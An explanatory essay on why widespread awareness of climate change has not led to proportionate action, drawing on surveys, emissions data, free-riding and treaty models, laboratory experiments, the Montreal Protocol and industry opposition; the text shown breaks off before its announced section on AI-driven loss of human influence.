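# Climate change: why widespread awareness has not produced proportionate action, and what that implies for AI-driven loss of influence

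## What was known, how many people knew it, and what was done

Climate change is the warming of the Earth caused by burning coal, oil and gas, clearing forests, and farming and manufacturing in ways that add heat-trapping gases to the air. Scientists have agreed on the main facts for decades, and most people in most countries now regard the warming as a threat. Yet global emissions in 2025 were close to the highest level ever recorded. Researchers give several rival explanations for this gap. The closing part covers what those explanations imply about whether people would do much if they came to know that AI was eroding their influence over economies, states and culture.

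### The science and the treaties

In November 1965 a panel of science advisers sent US President Lyndon Johnson a report on pollution, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*. An appendix by a group led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle covered carbon dioxide. The group expected the amount in the air to rise by about a quarter by 2000, and thought this might be enough to change the climate measurably. The only remedy they discussed was making the sea surface more reflective, and they did not mention burning less fuel.

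Fourteen years later the US National Academy of Sciences asked a small group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney to check the early climate models. The Charney report of 1979 estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research for governments, still gave 3°C as its best estimate in 2021, with a narrower range.

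The subject reached a wide public on 23 June 1988, when James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. Many colleagues thought he had gone further than the data allowed, and the IPCC was more careful in its first report, in 1990. It was certain that human emissions were building up in the air and would warm the surface, but it was not ready to say that humans had caused the warming seen so far, which was still about the size of natural swings. It expected a clear answer to take a decade or more. So governments knew the mechanism and the likely direction by 1990 at the latest, but proof that human-caused warming had already begun came later. The IPCC called the human influence "discernible" in 1995 and "unequivocal" in 2021.

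Other researchers measured the agreement among scientists directly. The historian Naomi Oreskes read 928 abstracts of climate papers for a 2004 article in *Science* and found none that rejected human activity as the cause of climate change. John Cook and colleagues (2013) rated almost 12,000 abstracts. About a third took a position on the cause, and 97% of those said it was human. Researchers rarely restate what their field takes for granted, but critics objected that the other two-thirds took no position. Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021) sampled papers published since 2012 and put the agreement above 99%.

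On paper, governments roughly kept pace with the science. They adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, two years after the first IPCC report, and promised to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but they set no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding cuts only for industrialised countries, which were to bring their emissions about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, over 2008–2012. The United States signed but never ratified it, and China and India had no limits under it. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each country writes its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. The shared aim is to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C.

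All three treaties try to secure a *public good*, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. A stable climate is one of the clearest examples, since no country can keep other countries from benefiting from its emissions cuts.

### Five things that surveys measure

Statements that "people care about climate change" usually run together several different attitudes. Pollsters measure them with different questions and get very different numbers.

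| Attitude | What it means | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Knowing that climate change is happening and that people cause it | Is the Earth warming, and if so, mainly why? |
| Concern | Seeing it as a serious threat | How serious a threat is it to your country over the next 20 years? |
| Priority | Ranking it high against other issues | What is the most important problem facing your country? |
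| Willingness to pay | Accepting a personal cost to limit it | Would you give up part of your income? |
| Support for a named policy | Backing one particular measure | Do you favour a higher tax on fossil fuels? |

Awareness of climate change is widespread, though less complete than people who follow the subject tend to assume. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues surveyed 59,000 people in 63 countries, and Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024) reports their average score for belief in climate change as 86%, with no country below 73%. That score combines answers on whether people cause the warming with answers on whether it is a serious threat and a global emergency, so it measures concern as well as awareness. A question about the cause alone can produce a much lower figure. Branch's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* reports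 a March 2026 survey in which 48% of US adults said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity, 22% attributed the warming to natural patterns, 12% saw no solid evidence of warming and 17% were unsure. The share who named human activity has barely changed in ten years, and Democrats and Republicans are 54 points apart on it.

The World Risk Poll is the broadest source on public concern about climate change. Gallup interviewed more than 143,000 people in 140 countries for it during 2025. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026), 75% of adults call climate change a very or somewhat serious threat to their country over the next 20 years, up from 69% in 2019 and the highest share in the poll's four editions. All of the increase was in "somewhat serious" answers, which rose from 28% to 35%, while "very serious" answers went from 41% to 40%. "Don't know" answers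 fell from 18% to 11%, so people who had no opinion seem to have become moderately concerned.

The global average also hides opposite trends. Concern has risen in middle-income countries, largely because of China, where a switch to online interviews makes the trend less certain. In high-income countries, which have the most money to spend on the problem, the share of people who see climate change as a very serious threat has slipped to 49%, below half for the first time. In eight of these countries, including the United Kingdom, Spain and Canada, it has dropped by at least ten points since 2023.

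In the World Risk Poll, 71% of US adults see climate change as a threat, but only 48% told Pew that people are the main cause. The surveys differ in method, so the exact gap means little. Still, many Americans apparently worry about climate change without blaming it on human activity, which gives them less reason to think that cutting emissions would help.

Direct experience adds to concern in poorer countries. Pew Research Center's *People in Middle-Income Countries Say Climate Change Is Affecting Their Community* (2025) covers nine such countries, including Brazil, India, Nigeria and Indonesia. In the median country, 74% of adults said climate change was affecting the area where they live.

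### High concern, low priority

Few people name climate change as their country's most important problem. In 2025, Gallup asked adults in 107 countries an open question about the most important problem their country was facing. In the median country, 3% named the environment or climate change, compared with 23% for the economy, 10% for work, 8% for politics and 7% for safety, according to Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026). Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people per country, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

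Asking people to name the single most important problem is a severe test of concern about climate change, because someone who ranks it second counts the same as someone who never thinks about it. When Gallup asks Americans this question, about 1% name the environment, pollution or climate change. When Pew let people rate a list of problems one by one in April 2026, 39% called climate change a very big problem, according to Pew Research Center's *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems*. Even in Pew's survey, climate change ranked far below the affordability of health care (73%) and inflation (66%), so the question format does not fully explain its low rank.

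Different time horizons explain part of the contrast. *People and Climate Change* (Ipsos, 2026) reports two of the firm's own rankings. People put climate change first among the biggest risks of the next five to ten years, but eleventh among current worries in their country, behind issues such as crime, unemployment and inflation. Both answers can be sincere, but a government that faces an election within a year or two has more reason to respond to the second.

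Most people want their country to do more on climate change, even though they give it low priority. In the same 31-country Ipsos survey, from early 2026, 59% said their country should do more and only 15% disagreed. Agreement was higher in middle-income countries (71%) than in rich ones (53%). But people's sense of their own duty has weakened. Between 2021 and 2026, agreement that individuals who fail to act now are failing future generations fell in all 26 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both years, by 7 to 29 points.

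Willingness to pay is harder to measure, because survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would. In a 125-country study, 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but Ipsos found that half of its respondents wanted energy prices kept low even if emissions rose as a result. Ipsos also found that 55% would support paying more for energy if it made their country independent of foreign supplies. Evidently many people will accept a higher bill in principle, but their support depends a good deal on what they believe they are paying for. It may also depend on what they expect others to do. Economists use the term *conditional cooperator* for a person who contributes to a shared good if they believe that others do, and whether such a person would pay depends on who else they think is paying.

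Vlasceanu and colleagues asked about nine climate policies and found mean support of 72%, with a majority in favour even in the country where support was lowest. The nine ranged from protecting forests and expanding public transport to taxing fossil fuels. Few people have anything to lose from a protected forest, but a *carbon price* makes petrol and heating more expensive. It is a charge on each tonne emitted, which governments set through a tax or through permits that companies can trade. Average support across all nine policies is a poor guide to whether voters would back the ones that raise their bills.

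### What governments have done so far

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares projected emissions with the levels needed to meet the Paris Agreement's aims. It published its Emissions Gap Report 2026 on 21 October, and Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives the main numbers. Global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016.

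Total emissions in 2025 were very slightly below those of 2024, but UNEP declines to call this a peak, with good reason. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of the agency's executive summary, gives a margin of error of 5.5 billion tonnes either way, many times the size of the dip. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose again. A fall of about 0.5 billion tonnes in land-use emissions, partly due to fewer wildfires than in 2024, offset that rise. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

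*UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the world is about 1.4°C warmer than in pre-industrial times and on course for 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. If every country kept its pledges, warming would reach 2.6°C. This pledge-based projection is 0.1°C higher than a year earlier, which UNEP attributes to the formal US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised figures for past emissions. None of these projections is precise to a tenth of a degree. A separate UNEP report of September 2026, which Argus Media covered, put warming under current policies at 2.6°C.

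UNEP has also given up on limiting warming to 1.5°C without first exceeding it. It now measures governments against a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow this path, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, or 5.7% a year, and later remove roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. UNEP is unsure that removal on that scale is possible. The new pledges, which about two-thirds of countries have submitted, would cut emissions by 11–15% by 2035 if governments carried them out in full.

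### Proportionate to what?

To call this response too small is to compare it with something, and three comparisons are common. They give different verdicts.

The obvious comparison is with the Paris limits, because governments chose these themselves and we need no outside theory of what they ought to want. They are clearly failing to meet them. Current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming, while the agreement says well below 2°C. The pledges amount to about a third, at best, of the cut needed by 2035 on the lowest-overshoot path. For anyone who thinks that path unrealistic, UNEP has a looser one with a two-in-three chance of keeping peak warming to 1.9°C, but the pledges also fall well short of the 24% cut it needs by 2035. One can object that the limits were a diplomatic bargain, and that nobody showed them to be worth their cost.

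Economists try to meet that objection with cost-benefit analysis. They model the economy and the climate, put a money value on the damage from warming, and look for the path on which the cost of cutting emissions by one more tonne equals the damage that the cut prevents. William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this kind of work, at the time favoured a path that reached about 3.5°C of warming in 2100. In 2020 Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated the climate science and damage estimates in his model, and ran it with a range of expert views on how much weight future generations should get. Under about three-quarters of those views, the best target was 2°C or less. In the version of the model that Nordhaus published with Lint Barrage in 2024, the best path reached a little under 3°C.

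On temperature alone, 2.8°C is close to the optimum in the Barrage and Nordhaus model and far above what Hänsel and colleagues would accept. The shortfall is clearer in carbon prices. All these models assume that every country charges a carbon price equal to the damage a tonne of emissions causes, which Barrage and Nordhaus put at more than $50 and the US Environmental Protection Agency put at $190 in 2023. The World Bank counted carbon prices on only about 28% of global emissions in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund's estimates of the average price across all emissions were around $5 a tonne in the early 2020s. That average overstates the gap because it leaves out subsidies and regulations, which governments also use. Even so, few economists in this tradition would call present policy sufficient.

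The record looks much better when compared with a world that had no climate policy. In 2014 the IPCC expected warming of 3.7–4.8°C by 2100 if governments made no further effort. The current projection is one to two degrees lower. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser (2020) compared countries as they passed climate laws and estimated that, without those laws, the world would have emitted 5.9 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide in 2016, which is more than the United States emitted that year. The slowdown in emissions growth suggests a reduction of similar size. If emissions had kept rising at 1.7% a year after 2015, they would have been roughly 5 billion tonnes higher in 2025.

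Policy accounts for only part of this. Clean energy became cheaper, only partly because of policy, and some of the old projections assumed more coal than anyone was likely to burn. Forecasters also change their methods. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) records a fall in projected warming under current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in a single year, of which 0.1°C came from new methods. UNEP nevertheless finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that the agency gives the Paris Agreement a key role in lowering the projections. An explanation of the shortfall therefore has to allow for the fact that many governments have taken a fair amount of action and made some sacrifices to do so.

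## The free-riding explanation

Governments could fully understand the danger and still do too little about it, because each gains by leaving the cost to the others. Economists call this *free-riding*, which means enjoying a public good while others pay for it. William Nordhaus, writing in The New York Review of Books, called free-riding the fundamental reason for slow progress on climate change. He thought the usual explanations each played a part too, including an ill-informed public, lobbying by oil and coal companies, high costs and distant benefits.

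The idea predates climate policy. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group will rarely contribute to something that benefits them all unless someone compels them or rewards them individually. Three years later, the biologist Garrett Hardin described herders who share a pasture. Each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's remedy was coercion that people agree to impose on themselves. Within a country, a government can do this with a tax.

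Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, described climate change as the largest market failure ever, because emitters harm people all over the world without paying for it. There is no world government to make them pay, and Nordhaus stressed in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that countries join treaties only by consent. People apply the same reasoning to overfishing, arms races and competition between AI developers.

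### An example with ten countries

Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries. Cutting a tonne of emissions costs the country that does it $40 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, $10 of it in each country.

A country that cuts a tonne alone pays $40, avoids $10 of damage to itself and loses $30 overall. If all ten cut a tonne, each pays $40, avoids $100 of damage and gains $60. But a country that does nothing while the other nine cut gains $90. Whatever the others do, each country is $30 better off if it does not cut. So nobody cuts, and each country misses out on a $60 gain. This is a *collective action problem*, in which each party does best by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. Game theorists call this version a prisoners' dilemma.

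All ten governments in the example know exactly what cutting emissions costs and how much damage emissions do, but this doesn't change their decisions. Learning that the damage is worse might not change them either. If scientists found that a tonne did $300 of damage, a country that cut a tonne alone would avoid $30 of damage to itself and still lose $10. Awareness could change the outcome if it led voters to care about harm in the other nine countries, but then they would no longer be judging policy by national self-interest.

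A government that free-rides still has reason to make some cuts. In the example, any country would cut a tonne that cost it less than $10. In Nordhaus's model, a self-interested country sets a carbon price equal to its share of the world economy multiplied by the *social cost of carbon*, the estimated money value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. With ten equal countries, each country's price is 10% of the efficient level. Using the actual sizes of national economies, Nordhaus estimated that the world average price would be about 12% of the efficient level. A more detailed model gave 11%.

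The actual average price of around $5 a tonne is close to a tenth of what Barrage and Nordhaus recommend. This only weakly supports the theory, because the fraction is much smaller if we use the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate, and other explanations of the shortfall also predict low prices.

The theory also predicts that large countries will do more in proportion to their income, because they suffer more of the damage from their own emissions, while small countries will do very little. Chen and Zeckhauser (2016), in *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World*, call the behaviour of small countries "cheap riding". As the theory predicts, they found that larger nations promised much more relative to national income in their pledges before the 2015 Paris conference. However, these pledges do not show whether countries went on to cut emissions, or whether governments hold back because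 others might act instead.

### Why treaties tend to be small or weak

All ten countries would gain from cutting together, so they have a reason to sign a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties would last if any member could leave. He called a treaty *self-enforcing* if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A chapter published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, sets out his simplest case.

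In the model, all countries are identical. Each unit of emissions cuts brings every country the same benefit, no matter where it happens or how much the world has already cut. The cost to a country rises with the square of what it cuts, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country that cuts *q* units therefore gets a net benefit of *wQ* − *cq*²/2, where *Q* is the world's total cuts and *w* and *c* are constants. If we choose units that make *w* and *c* equal to 1, we can derive the result in five steps.

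1. A country outside the treaty cuts until the next unit costs as much as that unit is worth to it alone. It cuts 1 unit, at a cost of ½.
2. A treaty with *k* members counts the benefit to all of them. Each member cuts until the next unit costs *k*, so it cuts *k* units, at a cost of *k*²/2.
3. A member that leaves goes back to cutting 1 unit and saves (*k*² − 1)/2.
4. It also loses something. Its own cuts fall by *k* − 1. The *k* − 1 remaining members have one country fewer to care about, so each of them cuts one unit less. Total cuts fall by 2(*k* − 1), and the departing country loses that much benefit.
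5. Staying is worthwhile if the saving is no larger than the loss: (*k*² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(*k* − 1). This simplifies to *k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0, or (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0, which holds only when *k* is between 1 and 3.

So at most three countries stay in. The number of countries in the world appears nowhere in the condition, so the limit is the same for ten countries as for two hundred. As a treaty grows, the saving from leaving rises with the square of its membership, while the loss rises only in proportion. Barrett's own figures for ten countries show the temptation growing:

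| Members of the treaty | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 6,200 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 32,600 |

The three-country treaty raises the world's total net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the treaty captures about 12% of the possible gain.

Barrett argues that a treaty can attract many members if it requires little more of them than they would do anyway, which is likely when members write their own pledges. This may explain why nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement despite the incentive to free-ride.

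The figure of three depends on the assumptions about cost. If each tonne costs a flat $40, as in the ten-country example, a treaty of five would hold. Five members gain $50 from each tonne that one of them cuts, but if one left, the remaining four would gain only $40 and have no reason to continue. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) found that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can sustain it on others. Karp and Simon (2012) identified conditions under which a large treaty is stable even when there is a lot to gain from it. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) shows that more countries may also sign when politicians want sustainable policies in future but are tempted to put consumption first while in office. Three is therefore not a forecast, but the weakness behind it is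 more general. If the only penalty for leaving is that the other members cut a little less, it will often be too small to stop countries leaving.

### Repeated play and many-level cooperation

Countries set climate policy year after year, so they can punish one another for past behaviour. Suppose the ten countries agree to cut a tonne each every year, and to stop for good if anyone cheats. A country that cheats gains $90 instead of $60 in the first year and nothing after that, so it will not cheat unless it cares very little about the future.

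The threat is hard to believe because, if one country cheats, the other nine still gain $50 each per year by carrying on without it and would lose that by stopping. Barrett objected in the same FAO chapter that countries in this position would renegotiate and start cooperating again. A potential cheat can foresee this. Milder punishments can work, but they get weaker as the number of countries grows.

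Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, questioned whether people are as trapped as Hardin supposed. She had studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local users had managed well for generations. They made their own rules, watched one another and fined offenders. In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, she argued that cities, regions, firms and households should not wait for a global treaty. Many cuts in emissions bring local benefits, such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills, and conditional cooperators will do more if they see their neighbours contributing.

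Local benefits reduce the incentive to free-ride. In the ten-country example, a country that gained $35 in better health from each tonne it cut would act alone, since it would get back $45 for the $40 it spent. But once governments have made the cuts that pay for themselves locally, the expensive ones remain. Ostrom's fishers could also see and punish overfishing, and such monitoring and punishment are much harder among countries. She acknowledged that free-riding would persist and that some emissions would move to places with weaker rules.

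### Climate clubs and the EU border charge

Nordhaus proposed using trade to penalize free-riding. Members of his *climate club* would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Trade is worth so much to most countries that even a small tariff could cost them more than cutting emissions would.

He gives a numerical example for the United States, with a carbon price of $25 a tonne and all other rich countries already in the club. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club. With a 4% tariff, it is $44.1 billion better off inside, mainly because members collect tariffs from outsiders instead of paying them.

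Nordhaus then simulated the choices of 15 countries and regions. With no tariff, none joined. At a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff captured all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, many countries stayed out even with a 10% tariff, because they preferred paying it to cutting emissions so much. The club works best at carbon prices that many economists now consider too low, though cheaper clean technology would make higher prices easier to accept. The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to forbid retaliation. If outsiders did retaliate, the trade war could easily cost more than the tariff.

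The European Union runs a partial version, the carbon border adjustment mechanism, which charges importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen for the emissions from producing these goods. The EU created it to replace the free emission permits that had protected its own industry from competitors with lower carbon costs (Neder 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*).

The charge has applied since January 2026, but importers have not yet paid it. They will start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027, at a price that follows the EU's own carbon auctions (European Commission, *First CBAM certificate price now available*, 2026). The opening price is €75.36 a tonne (Stone, *EU carbon border levy certificate price confirmed for first quarter of 2026*, 2026). On 1 December 2026 EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the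 charge to 417 more products containing significant amounts of iron, steel or aluminium from January 2028 (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). The deal, which both institutions still have to adopt formally, also allows temporary exemptions in serious and unforeseen circumstances.

The EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) does resemble a club in one respect, because importers can deduct carbon prices already paid abroad. The rules explicitly recognise Turkey's emissions trading system (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). A foreign government that charges its own exporters for carbon can thus keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. Britain plans its own border charge for 2027, which would cost importers much less (Silva 2026, *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027*).

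Nordhaus expected such charges to do little to bring countries into a club, because they cover only the carbon in traded goods. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a border charge would hardly affect its power stations. The EU's charge has also caused resentment that a club would have to overcome. India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU imposed it unilaterally, and the dispute flared up again at the COP30 climate conference in November 2025, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026).

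### Experiments with a danger point

In the examples so far, each tonne does the same damage. If the climate has a threshold beyond which damage suddenly becomes catastrophic, the incentives change. Researchers have tested this in the laboratory with real money.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it did not, they lost everything with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. A player who paid an equal share of the target would keep €20 if the group succeeded. At 90% risk, a player who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep only €4 on average, so players did better if their group reached the target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution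 in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the experiment, reports that only about half of the groups at 90% risk succeeded. One group in ten succeeded at 50% risk and none at 10%. Failing was sensible at 10% risk, since a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €36. It was not sensible at 90% risk, and the failures there suggest that some players did not trust the rest to pay.

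Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked what happens when players do not know where the threshold is. Groups of ten bought chips that stood for emissions cuts. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

When players know the threshold, cooperation can sustain itself. If everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who buys 14 saves €1 and loses €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, buying one chip fewer raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. This costs the player €0.20 on average (€0.15 from the added risk and the €0.05 the chip would have paid) and saves €1, so the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma again. In the experiment, cooperation collapsed when the threshold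 was uncertain, but not when the size of the loss was uncertain.

In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, the same researchers varied the width of the range. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report the results in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Disaster was avoided by 80% of groups with a known threshold of 150, by 40% with a range of 145–155, and by none with ranges of 140–160, 135–165 and 100–200. These results fit the value of an expensive chip to its buyer, which is about €0.80 in the 140–160 range and about €1.55 in the 145–155 range. The chip is worth more than its price only in the narrower range.

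Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether a warning halfway through a game like Milinski's could help groups contribute enough. In their study of 240 participants, 90% of groups contributed at least $120 when players knew that was the threshold, compared with 30% when players knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. A warning that narrowed the range to $108–132 raised the share to 70%, though with ten groups per condition the increase was not statistically significant. A vaguer warning, which gave a range of $84–156, raised it only to 40%.

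The experiments qualify the claim that knowledge makes no difference, although they differed from climate negotiations: the players were students with a few dozen euros at stake, and none had to win an election. Players cooperated when they knew that their own contribution could decide the outcome, but knowing only that a disaster lay somewhere ahead was not enough. Climate scientists can't locate thresholds to within a few per cent, and they don't expect catastrophe to begin exactly at the 2°C limit. Much of the damage from warming builds up gradually.

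### Why the ozone treaty worked

Governments have solved a global public-goods problem before. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 initially required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, and governments soon tightened this to a complete phase-out. Every UN member state has joined, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

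The biggest difference from climate change was the cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even acting alone, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion, so it had no reason to wait for other countries. It was like a country in the ten-country example getting back far more than the $40 it spent to cut a tonne.

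Substitutes kept down the cost of phasing out CFCs. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. It could expect to sell the replacements at a higher price, so the treaty did not threaten its business the way a phase-out of oil threatens an oil company.

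Poorer countries had less to gain from the treaty and more reason to stay out, so it used trade restrictions and funding to encourage them to join. Members banned imports of CFCs from non-members, and later imports of products that contained them. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer trading partners for these goods, so staying out became more costly. In Barrett's model of a treaty without penalties, by contrast, growing membership makes leaving more tempting. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra costs. China and India joined soon after members agreed to set up the fund.

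Nobody can say exactly how much each of these measures contributed. Members rarely had to use the trade ban because nearly every country joined, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it was unnecessary. The US figures suggest that low costs would have been enough for some rich countries, while the ban and the fund probably mattered more elsewhere. Better knowledge does not explain why governments acted more effectively on ozone than on climate. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, when scientists had known about the Antarctic ozone hole for only two years and had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused it. When governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol ten years later, the IPCC had found a discernible human influence on the climate. But fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and had no cheap substitute, and the treaty contained neither a trade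 penalty nor any other strong reason to join.

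## The explanation from organised opposition

The free-riding explanation treats each country as a single decision-maker that weighs its own costs and benefits. But a policy that benefits a country as a whole can still ruin some of its companies, and those companies can fight it. Political scientists use the term *distributive conflict* for a struggle within a country between those who gain from a policy and those who lose. Researchers who see climate politics this way argue that policy stalled because the losers were few, organised and close to government, while the people who stood to gain were many and scattered, and many lived abroad or were not yet born.

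### Few losers and many winners

Olson also argued that small groups can act together much more easily than large ones, because each member has enough at stake to make contributing worthwhile.

Suppose a climate law would cost ten companies $500 million each and benefit 100 million households by $100 each. Its total benefit would be $10 billion and its total cost $5 billion. A company that spends $10 million on lobbying breaks even if this lowers the law's chance of passing by two percentage points. A household that spends $20 worth of its time supporting the law would have to raise that chance by 20 points to break even, which no single household can do. So only the companies lobby, even if every household knows what the law is worth to it.

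The companies could free-ride on one another too, but ten firms can see who isn't paying, and they usually have a trade association to split the cost. Free-riding therefore weakens domestic supporters of climate policy as well as cooperation between countries. Economists use the same reasoning to explain why sugar tariffs survive even though they cost shoppers more than they earn farmers, and it is one reason to watch what AI companies spend on politics.

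### A fight over whose assets keep their value

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes the conflict in terms of what people own. Assets such as oil fields, coal plants, cattle farms and car factories add to warming, while assets such as coastal property, fisheries and farms in dry regions lose value because of it. Climate policy lowers the value of the first group and protects the second, so their owners want opposite things from government.

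The theory assumes that owners of more valuable assets have more political power. They can pay for lobbying, and governments hesitate to harm large employers even when nobody lobbies. Owners fight harder when they can't easily sell their assets or put them to another use. An investment fund can sell its oil shares in a day, but an oil company's capital is tied up in reserves, rigs and refineries that have few other uses. Colgan and colleagues call politics "existential" when an owner could entirely lose something of central importance. An oil company facing such a loss has reason to oppose a policy no matter how much everyone else would gain from it.

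This explanation and free-riding predict different behaviour. A free-rider is happy for other countries to cut their emissions, but Saudi Arabia opposes such cuts because those countries would buy less oil. Colgan and colleagues point to Saudi Arabia's efforts to undermine the IPCC's report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. A country that merely wanted others to pay for emissions cuts would have little reason to do this.

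The balance of power can also shift over time, because each policy that shrinks the coal industry leaves it with less money and fewer workers to fight the next one. When the industry blocks a policy, it keeps that strength. But the theory does not easily explain why insurers and coastal landowners, who are rich and own threatened assets, have not fought for emissions cuts nearly as hard as oil companies have fought against them. Colgan and colleagues expect these owners to mobilise as the damage grows. They may not, because the benefit of cutting emissions is a public good even for people with a great deal to lose. A landowner who wants to save a beach house gets far more from a sea wall than from a national carbon price.

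### Opponents in both parties, before and after a law passes

Matto Mildenberger, a political scientist, argues in *Carbon Captured* (2020) that polluting industries usually have allies in parties on both sides. Business owners in carbon-heavy industries have influence in parties of the right, and unions that represent their workers have influence in parties of the left. He calls this *double representation*. An election is therefore unlikely to remove the opposition to climate policy, because whichever side wins, somebody in the governing coalition wants to protect the industry.

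In July 1997, five months before governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound rich countries but not poor ones, or that would seriously harm the US economy. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, co-sponsored the resolution. The main federation of American unions opposed Kyoto, as did much of business. This fits Mildenberger's account, but also the free-riding explanation, since the senators objected to a treaty that would not require China and India to limit their emissions.

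In Norway, industry and unions take part in drafting policy, and the country introduced a carbon tax in 1991, well before most others. The tax applied to offshore oil and gas but spared much of heavy industry. Mildenberger concludes that when polluters help draft climate policy, it tends to come early and to protect them from much of the cost. In the United States, polluters also fight policy from outside the drafting process, and it comes late or not at all.

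The conflict over a law continues after it passes. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes followed clean-energy laws in four US states. Opponents often underestimated a law when legislators passed it, because nobody knew how it would work in practice. Once they saw what it would cost them, they went back to legislators, regulators and courts to weaken it. By then most of the law's supporters had moved on to other issues.

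Ohio is one of her cases. In 2008 its legislators voted almost unanimously to make utilities get 12.5% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. They froze the requirement in 2014, and in 2019 cut it to 8.5% while subsidising nuclear and coal plants. FirstEnergy, a utility that stood to benefit from the subsidies, later admitted paying about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the state's House of Representatives, and a jury convicted him of racketeering in 2023. Few cases involve outright bribery, but Stokes argues more generally that a company affected by a law has a reason to keep fighting it every year, while most voters have no comparable reason to keep defending it.

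### Spreading doubt and lobbying

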